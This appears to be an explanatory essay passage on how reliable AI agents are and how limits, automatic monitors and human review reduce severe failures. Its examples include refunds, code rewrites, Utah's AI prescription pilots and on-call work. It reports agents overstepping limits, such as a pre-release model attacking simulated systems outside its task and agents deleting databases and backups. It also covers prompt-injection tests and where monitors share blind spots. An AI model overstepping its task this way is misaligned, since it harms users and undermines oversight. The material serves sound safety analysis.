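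That is a good reason to measure reliability separately. But it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that severe failures fall at roughly the same rate as ordinary ones, long before either reaches zero. Only measuring both can show whether this is true, and the results so far conflict.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), an older study often cited in support of the pessimistic view, compared several families of models. The models did better on tasks that people found easy, but users could not fully depend on even the larger and more instructable models in any range of easy tasks.

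Later results have made the study's title outdated, but not that finding. Dong and colleagues found that the gap between a model's IFEval accuracy and the share of prompts it got right in all ten versions was 54.7% for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 18.3% for GPT-5. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, though often no more consistent. But METR still sees models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them.

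A newer model can also be less safe in some respects than the one it replaces. OpenAI tests whether models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 99.8% on one such test and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. The failure rate therefore rose roughly 18-fold, from about 0.2% to 3.7%. He doubts that a test on which a model scores 99.8% is realistic, and resisting an attacker is a different skill from avoiding accidents.

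Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, but in AISI's tests a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated systems outside its task far more often than Sol did. The tests differed in too many ways to show which model is safer overall, though they do show that a model can improve on ordinary coding work and do more damage in another setting.

### Which version of the claim survives

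Better instruction following can reduce severe failures. Training GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions made unsafe behavior about nine times rarer, and the most severe rule violations on the airline tasks fell faster than ordinary failures. But gains on ordinary tasks don't necessarily carry over to rare severe failures, and how much they do may depend on the kind of failure.

The refund shop therefore can't assume that a new model with a tenth of the routine errors is also ten times less likely to rerun a batch of payments. It could test this by simulating a few hundred payment outages with each model. If the old model reruns the batch in 10% of them and the new one in 1%, the shop has good evidence that the new model is less prone to that failure, but it would still need a separate test for deleted tables.

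## Which work can AI do today without someone checking each result?

Nobody can yet directly measure the rates of most kinds of severe failure, so an employer deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work also has to consider what happens after an error. It matters especially whether a person or program will notice the error quickly and with little effort, and whether anyone can reverse it.

| | People can reverse the error | Nobody can reverse the error |
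|---|---|---|
| Noticed quickly | Rewriting the software tool Bun in a new programming language | Trading cryptocurrency |
| Noticed late | Filing a legal brief that contains invented quotations | Renewing a prescription for a blood thinner |

People have used AI in all four ways, although a doctor still approves the prescriptions. Even an agent that fails often may be worth running unchecked if people notice its errors quickly and can reverse them. If they can do neither, the agent's severe failure rate must be lower than ordinary tests can confirm.

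Tasks under the same job title can belong in different cells. Renewing a prescription for an allergy tablet involves much the same questions as renewing one for a blood thinner, but a mistake with the allergy tablet may cause a week of sneezing, while a mistake with the blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Employers can also move work between cells, for example by keeping backups.

### Proofs and programs

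Mathematics comes closest to work that needs no human check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician states a theorem in a formal language, an AI system writes a proof, and a small program checks every step against the rules of logic. The program rejects a wrong proof at once, so even an AI system that fails 999 times in 1,000 can be useful.

A proof checker such as Lean can't tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If she leaves out a condition, the AI may correctly prove something trivial. People translated International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, attempted them. Someone still has to read the statement, which may be a few lines long even when the proof runs to hundreds. If the proof is in ordinary prose, an expert has to read all of it and may miss a gap,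 as experts sometimes do with each other's proofs.

Tests give programmers a weaker version of the same protection, since they cover only the situations that someone thought to include. The 2026 rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how much protection they can give. Bun's creator, Sumner, had written it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and he moved it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, and that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

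The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. He spent about three hours discussing the rewrite with Claude before any coding began, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* A rewrite is an unusually favourable case because the old program's behaviour defines what the new one should do.

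The first Rust version still had defects. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system wrote in May before any release, lists 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, passages that give up some of Rust's protection by making the programmer responsible for checks the compiler would normally make. An unsafe block isn't necessarily a bug, but the audit concluded that most could be removed.

A user found a worse problem the same month. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026), a function that the compiler treated as safe could leave the program pointing to memory it no longer controlled. The fault appeared only under specific patterns of use, so someone had to look for it, and a program with such a fault can pass thousands of tests.

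Bun's team released the new version in stages. Anthropic's Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a slightly faster start. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the new version. The database company Prisma had struggled with memory leaks in Bun 1.3 and with a connection pool that couldn't recover after a pause. Prisma reports that the Rust version handled both.

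Prisma's experience shows that the human-written version had serious bugs too, but we can't tell from it which version has fewer, because users may not have encountered the new version's rarer bugs yet. A fairer comparison would count memory errors in both versions over the same amount of use.

Employers can replace much of the line-by-line reading with tests and a gradual release if the old version is easy to restore. This works for a tool whose faults cause crashes, but if a fault silently alters customers' records, restoring the old program won't repair them.

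### Phone calls and customer service

Meta is testing a feature that lets its AI agent, Muse, phone US businesses to book appointments, check stock and get quotes. The company gave half of its employees a version that can pass a call to a trained human. According to a Reuters report cited in Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, the human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time in tests. Calls by the AI alone succeeded less often, but the report has no figure for them.

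Some of the difference has little to do with ability. One insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised that an AI was calling. A more capable model might make the same call perfectly and still leave the user's problem unsolved.

Google met similar limits with Duplex, an earlier system for booking tables and appointments. In 2019, human callers started about a quarter of its calls, and people had to step in on 15% of the rest. About 64% of calls were therefore completed without a person. Duplex is much older than Muse, so these figures don't show what agents can do now. But outsiders can't tell how much of a service like this is automatic unless the company publishes both rates.

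Human callers failed on 2–5% of Meta's test calls. This is a rare direct measurement of how often people fail at a job that companies want to automate. Using human callers also carried other risks. One contractor made a racist reference during a call, and employees worried that private information would reach the call centre by mistake.

All of these figures count completed calls, whether or not the agent made the right booking. If a business hangs up, the agent can report the failure immediately and the user can try again. But if the agent books the wrong Thursday, the call counts as a success, and because no one checks the booking, the user finds out only on arriving at the restaurant. They can usually make another booking.

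Customer-service software has the same problem when a company measures it by the share of conversations that end without a human agent, because a conversation counts as resolved even if the customer believes a wrong answer and leaves. The Princeton study's airline test is stricter, and GPT-5.5 failed about a fifth of its runs on it. It is unclear whether an airline would do better with human clerks, since that would require testing clerks on the same tasks.

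In a real shop, customers are more likely to report errors that lose them money than errors that lose the shop money. A customer who doesn't receive a refund she is owed will complain, so the shop learns of the mistake without checking, but a customer who is refunded twice may keep quiet. A refund agent can therefore have a low complaint rate while it steadily overpays, and the shop will find out only by comparing payments with orders.

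### Long research tasks

In research, people often notice errors late. A team can usually rerun a flawed experiment, but by then it may have spent weeks building on the result. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A finished task is therefore poor evidence that the agent could have finished it alone.

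People sometimes interrupt an AI agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why people interrupt Claude Code. In 32% of interruptions, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, they had enough help to continue by themselves. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches.

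New employees also ask questions during a day's work. To show that agents need more help than people, OpenAI would have to count how often its researchers consult colleagues on tasks of the same length. For now, though, an employer who plans to leave an agent alone overnight should expect many long tasks to stall or go wrong without someone to ask.

### False quotations in court

Errors can go unnoticed even when they are easy to check for. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and hadn't checked the quotations before filing it.

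Looking up a quotation in a legal database takes a minute or two, so checking all 23 would have taken under an hour. The opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look for mistakes, but they apparently noticed none until the court raised the matter. The court took this into account when it declined to make him pay their fees.

Such errors are partly reversible. A lawyer can withdraw a false quotation before a judge relies on it, but the fine and the damage to his reputation remain. A client may also lose an argument that real cases would have supported.

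Lawyers misquoted cases long before chatbots, and courts don't count how many briefs involve AI or how many false quotations go unnoticed. The sanctions therefore can't show whether lawyers who use AI make more mistakes than those who don't. They do show that a firm should ask who will check a result and when, rather than whether someone could check it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Medicine offers the most closely documented attempt to remove the human check from work whose errors can be permanent. Utah has temporarily waived some of its licensing rules so that a company called Doctronic can test an AI system that renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed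 it, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
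4. If the answers fit its guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 medicines, including statins, contraceptives and antidepressants. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, although the same memo notes that kidney tests are relevant to it. The list also includes blood thinners such as apixaban, and it originally included flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed removing flecainide. It also proposed that patients on three drugs that prevent clots answer questions about bleeding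 before each refill, with any worrying answer going to a doctor. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list.

The system also has less information than a patient's regular doctor could have. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not recent blood test results or a new kidney disease that the patient forgets to mention. The memo acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records, partly because a requirement could exclude the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no regular primary-care provider.

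### From 250 reviewed patients to none

Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards, and after that they review a sample of 5–10% each month. The work would become unsupervised from patient 251, because a patient could already be taking the drug when a doctor reads the case.

Even if those 250 cases contained no serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Doctronic's proposal lists agreement between the AI and the doctors as a benchmark for moving on, but sets no pass mark. For a later Utah pilot by a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires an agreement rate above 98% for the system's first 250 decisions and above 99% for the next 1,000.

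Doctronic's early results would not meet that standard. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. A second doctor then looked at the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that one doctor or the other had approved 97% of the recommendations by the end. Out of every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

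| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, the second doctor approved | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor approved | 2 |
| AI referred the patient and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| AI referred the patient and the doctor thought it overcautious | 9 |

Colleagues often did not share the first doctors' objections, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the AI. But the second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered renewals that a first doctor had questioned and not those that a first doctor might have approved too easily.

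The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom or the patient left something out, the doctors would probably miss it too. They worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

Agreement rates don't measure severity either. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's project page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its own disagreements with doctors on a published scale, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are encouraging, but a doctor was then approving every prescription, so the absence of harm is partly due to the doctors.

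The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend it because a physician reviewed every refill. That argument will no longer apply once the pilot enters its second phase.

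In October 2026, nine months after the best-known test of autonomous prescribing launched, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve each prescription renewal. The test had therefore produced no evidence about prescribing without prior review.

Keeping the doctor can also harm patients. The office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If some patients run out of blood-pressure tablets while they wait weeks for an appointment, a fast system with occasional errors might do less harm than a careful one they can't reach. The office said in its update that it did not yet have robust evidence of such benefits.

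### How often do doctors and pharmacists make serious errors?

A fair test of the Utah system would compare its mistakes with those in ordinary renewals. According to the office's memo, doctors work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, though national data on how carefully they check are limited. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of some drugs without contacting the prescriber. The human standard may be lower than critics of the pilot assume, but it's hard to tell without a measured error rate.

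Pharmacy dispensing, a related task, offers a rough comparison. *National observational study of prescription dispensing accuracy and safety in 50 pharmacies* (Flynn, Barker and Carnahan, 2003) found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, or 1.7%, and judged five of them clinically important, about one in 900 prescriptions. If an AI system made important errors at that rate, a review of 250 cases would contain none about three times in four. Doctors could therefore approve a system that makes important errors as often as these pharmacies, or several times as often, without having seen one.

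*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with doctors on clinical advice in general. It used 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had consulted a specialist, and experts rated how harmful each possible recommendation would be. The 31 models tested gave severely harmful advice in up to 22.2% of cases, but the best models scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than generalist doctors.

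About three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Patients are unlikely to notice an omission, because nothing in the advice looks wrong. A drug-renewal system that never asks for a blood test could fail the same way.

The 22.2% comes from the worst performer, on cases difficult enough that a doctor had asked for help, so simple renewals should go wrong less often. Based on the comparison with doctors, a patient who has to choose between a top model and a tired generalist might reasonably prefer the model, but a health system that can use both, with each checking for the other's omissions, has less reason to remove either.

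### Creams before blood thinners

Utah's newer pilots come closer to matching supervision to the harm an error could do. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne. HealthDay reports that a doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' weekly, once they have gone out. After that, a doctor will check at least 10% each month.

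Nolla's AI can start a new treatment, which Doctronic's can't, yet Nolla's first stage is less than half as long because its medicines are likely to do less harm. All eight are creams, gels or other products for the skin, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients can see these effects themselves and stop using the product.

The other new pilots reduce supervision more cautiously. August AI will renew long-term medicines for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an initial stage of professional review in both, and HealthDay reports that each company needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce that review. Legion's system, which also renews prescriptions, must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal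 thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These rules depend on the AI recognising the warning signs, so they are least reliable when it has misunderstood the patient.

### How much freedom do people give agents now?

Most agents still work under some kind of supervision. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by its customers' agents through its public API. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

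These shares are reassuring, but they count actions rather than tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower the chance for most tasks and raise it for a few. Either way, the sample of nearly a million calls would contain about 8,000 irreversible ones.

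"A person involved in some way" is also a weaker condition than a person who checks each result, so the share of actions that no one checks is probably higher than the remaining 27%. But some customers may review results in ways that Anthropic can't see, which would lower that share. Claude classified single actions without their context, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones.

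Anthropic also had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. Routine checks on whether computer systems were running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. People seem to give agents the most freedom in some of the lowest-risk jobs.

There are exceptions. Agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which is low for trades that can lose money permanently. The trades may have been simulated, which would justify the rating. Even system checks can be riskier than they look. An engineer soon notices a false alarm, but may not learn that the agent missed a real fault until there is an outage.

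People supervise AI less on harder tasks. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is tedious. More experienced users also supervise Claude Code less. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

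Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Watching can be a sensible way to save time when the risk is a coding error, since the user can restore the previous version. It offers much less protection against irreversible actions, because the user has to spot the mistake before the agent makes it. The PocketOS database took nine seconds to delete, and the typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds.

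## How much do limits, automatic checks and human review reduce the risk?

Clearer instructions, automatic checks and human approval reduce the risk from severe failures by making a bad action less likely to take effect. Narrow permissions, backups and spending limits reduce it by capping the damage a bad action can do. The refund shop can't measure how often its agent fails severely, so it needs to know which of these safeguards work without that figure.

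### Caps on damage

If an agent fails severely with probability p on each task and each failure costs L, the expected loss per task is p × L. The shop doesn't know p, but it can cap L.

Suppose the shop's genuine refunds never exceed $1,000 a day, and its payment system stops paying refunds once the day's total reaches $2,000. Rerunning a batch then costs at most $2,000 instead of $2 million. At one severe failure in 50,000 tasks, the expected loss falls from $40 a task to 4 cents. If failures were really ten times as common, the expected loss would be 40 cents a task, still well below the maximum acceptable loss of $1.60 for unsupervised work.

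A cap also makes testing practical. If each failure can lose at most $2,000, the break-even rate is $1.60 divided by $2,000, or 1 in 1,250. By the rule of three, the shop could support a claim that the failure rate is below this with 3,750 runs without a failure, instead of 3.75 million.

The limit has to apply to the daily total. A limit of $500 per refund wouldn't stop the batch rerun, because each of the thousands of payments is small. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Engineers can test a limit by attempting a transfer above it. Even if the limit failed one time in 1,000, that would add only about 4 cents to the expected loss per task.

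| Measure | Most that the shop can lose | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Whatever the agent's account can reach | The harm is inside those systems |
| Separate backups | Work done since the last backup | The agent's account can delete the backups too, as seemed to happen at PocketOS |
| Delayed deletion | Nothing, if someone cancels in time | Nobody notices before the delay ends |
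| Daily spending limit | The limit | The harm isn't a payment, such as a data leak |

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Users could not undo the harm in 40% of the cases where the reports made clear whether they could. Harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases, which is the most that confining agents to that folder could have prevented. Most users noticed the harm immediately, which suggests that a delay before deletion would often prevent the loss. But people are more likely to report damage they have noticed.

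The researchers also built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system. Eleven tasks is a small sample, and users still have to read the changes to catch what agents miss. The system also can't reverse effects outside the files, such as a sent email or a leaked password.

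### Layered checks and shared blind spots

When a cap isn't possible, an employer can add checks. Suppose an agent fails severely once in 10,000 tasks. A check that catches 90% of these failures reduces the rate to one in 100,000. If a second check also catches 90%, and the two miss failures independently, the rate falls to one in a million.

Checks often miss the same failures, however. If every check is blind to a share b of failures and misses a share m of the rest, k checks together miss

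b + (1 − b) × m^k

The table uses a blind spot of 20% and a miss rate of 10% on the other failures.

| Checks | Share of failures missed | Severe failures per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 |
| One with no blind spot | 10% | 1 |
| Two independent | 1% | 0.1 |
| One with a blind spot | 28% | 2.8 |
| Two with the same blind spot | 20.8% | about 2.1 |
| Any number with the same blind spot | more than 20% | more than 2 |

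The second check removes 90% of the remaining failures if it is independent, but only about a quarter if it has the same blind spot. Failures that share a cause in this way are called common-cause failures. For example, two models might both classify rerunning a failed batch as routine, or an outage might both trigger the rerun and disable the check.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often real checks miss the same actions, using 560 proposed actions that a check should have blocked. In one comparison, two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, so adding the second judge only halved the misses. Yang also tested a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action and use no model. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one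 of the judges, about as expected if their errors were independent.

A check that looks weaker alone can therefore add more when combined with others. Conversely, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Some actions are harder to recognise as dangerous, which may partly explain why different judges miss the same ones.

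The results depend on the actions tested. Developers had tuned the rules on part of the collection, and the rules missed more than half of a set from outside it. Yang also tested written examples rather than a live agent's actions.

It is less clear whether a judge from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. For the shop, a fixed rule that rejects already-paid batches is probably a better second check than another model.

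### A hundred false alarms for each failure

Even an accurate check is hard to use when failures are rare, because most of the tasks it flags are sound. Suppose a check detects 90% of severe failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound tasks. If one task in 10,000 fails severely, then in a million tasks the check flags 90 of the 100 failures and 9,999 sound tasks. A reviewer sees about 111 false alarms for each real failure. At the refund agent's rate of 1 in 50,000, the ratio is about 556 to one.

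Reading all 10,089 of these alarms at $2 each would still cost only about 2 cents per task, a hundredth of the cost of checking everything. But a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

Developers can make an automatic check raise fewer false alarms, but it then usually misses more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in which a separate model reads what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them.

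| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms per real catch, if one action in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | about 910 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | about 48 |

The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, so the true rate for the two stages combined could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

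Most false alarms in Anthropic's system don't reach a person. When the automatic check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Do people notice the rare bad action?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That could be sensible, because most requests are harmless, so the company tested whether people notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared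 after 50 or more requests.

Adding the testers to the automatic check would have reduced the share of commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their catches were independent of the check's. Perhaps the commands that the check missed also tended to look harmless to the testers.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no stake in the code, whereas a developer would probably look more carefully at a command that could delete her own database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

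Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, a model classified 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did.

The decline over a session fits a suggestion by several researchers that repeated requests can make human review less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, so a system that asks for approval 300 times may be less safe than one that asks five times. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as they accumulate in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit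 or fatigue rather than growing trust.

People do object when asked to approve something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Review at the shop might therefore work better if a clerk approved the day's refunds as a list with a total rather than one by one.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another saw only the actions that a model had flagged, and a third set its own rules in advance.

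| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions that people approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. That left most decisions for later, when they usually said yes. They blocked the fewest unrequested actions of any group but felt no less in control than the others.

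Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which might have been useful. But 35% of those asked to approve every action let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, as did 59% of those asked under their own rules. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Nobody had real files or money at stake.

Nobody has measured how well these checks would catch a refund agent's severe failures. If the rates from the coding tests also applied to refunds, the shop's $40 of severe losses per task would change as follows.

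| Measure | Severe losses left per task |
|---|---|
| Person who catches 13.6% of failures | $34.56 |
| Automatic check that catches 89% | $4.40 |
| Two model judges that both miss 5.2% | about $2.07 |
| Fixed rules and one judge that both miss 1.3% | about $0.50 |
| Daily limit of $2,000 and no check | $0.04 |

Only the last two are below $1.60. A tired reviewer who catches 5% of severe failures would save the shop $2 per task, which is what her review costs. The spending limit works best because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the failure, but it limits only financial losses.

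### Passing on the uncertain cases

A shop can leave its clerk fewer refunds to review by having the agent handle those it is sure of and pass the rest to the clerk. This method, called escalation by confidence, requires the agent's confidence to be well calibrated and to discriminate between correct and incorrect decisions.

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refunds and get 900 right. The first reports 90% confidence on every refund. The second reports 98% confidence on 800 refunds and gets 784 of them right. It reports 58% on the other 200 and gets 116 right. Both agents are perfectly calibrated. The shop sends each agent's 200 least certain refunds to a clerk.

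| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds sent to the clerk | 200, chosen at random because all have the same rating | the 200 rated 58% |
| Errors among the 800 unchecked refunds | 80 | 16 |
| Error rate of unchecked refunds | 10% | 2% |

A third agent that rated the second agent's two groups at 70% and 60% would be badly calibrated but as useful as the second, because the shop could learn from its records that work the agent rates at 70% is correct 98% of the time.

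On the tests that Rabanser and colleagues ran, some of the newest models could barely tell their successes from their failures. An agent that can't tell when it is likely to fail "cannot escalate appropriately", according to Princeton University's submission. Agents do adjust somewhat to difficulty. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping to ask at the right moments.

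Yan also tested escalation in a program that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, so that a user's rules can apply to them. When a rule should have blocked a tool, the program let it through 14% of the time. Passing low-confidence cases to the user cut that to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the program had made them with high confidence.

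Referring a case to a person helps only if someone deals with it. One of the judges in Yang's study asked for human review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Five of the study's conclusions reverse depending on whether those requests are counted as catches or misses, and Yang had no data on whether a person would have made the right decision.

### Guaranteed error limits

Statisticians can turn a confidence threshold into a guarantee with a method called conformal risk control. The shop takes n past refunds with known outcomes and picks a target error rate α. For each possible threshold, it counts the refunds that the agent would have handled alone and got wrong, k. It then uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

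(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the shop has 999 past refunds and a target of 1%, it can set a threshold that lets through up to nine errors. The chance that the agent handles the next refund alone and gets it wrong is then at most 1%, averaged over the samples the shop might have drawn.

The method works even if the confidence ratings are poor, but the agent then has to escalate more refunds. If the ratings don't distinguish right decisions from wrong ones at all, it may have to escalate nearly everything to meet the target. The guarantee assumes that the shop recorded past outcomes correctly and that future refunds come from the same mix as past ones, which a new payment system or a holiday rush would change. And because the limit applies to the average across all refunds, the agent could still get every foreign-currency refund wrong if there were few of them.

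Like ordinary testing, the method needs a very large number of past cases to guarantee a very low rate of severe failures. Even if none of n past cases contained an error, the formula can't guarantee a rate below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 1.25 million requires about 1.25 million past refunds with known outcomes.

An agent may also be highly confident in an action that causes a severe failure. If the refund agent identifies rerunning the batch as the obvious fix, it will give that action a high confidence score and go ahead. The shop should therefore require approval for any irreversible action, however confident the agent is.

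### Agents on call

Engineers disagree about how far to trust these safeguards in on-call work, where software companies keep someone available day and night to respond when a service breaks. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond first, because they can follow thousands of signals that no person has time to read. The agents would fix what they can and wake an engineer only for new problems. Tane is building a product that does this.

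Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many incidents, but worries that an agent may make an incident worse by trying to fix one it can't. The engineers who arrive later will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did. They may also have to work against an agent that is still making changes.

An agent could reduce total downtime and still make the worst outages longer. Suppose engineers would take an hour to fix each of 100 incidents. An agent instead fixes 95 of them in ten minutes each and makes the other five worse. If those five take ten hours each, total downtime falls from 100 hours to about 66, but the longest outage is ten times as long. If they take more than about 17 hours each, total downtime rises too.

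Anthropic uses an agent as first responder when its system for testing and releasing code fails. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its proposed fixes are most often code changes that an engineer reviews before they take effect. The company doesn't report how often the analysis is wrong, so the account is better evidence that agents can speed up diagnosis than that they can safely make repairs alone.

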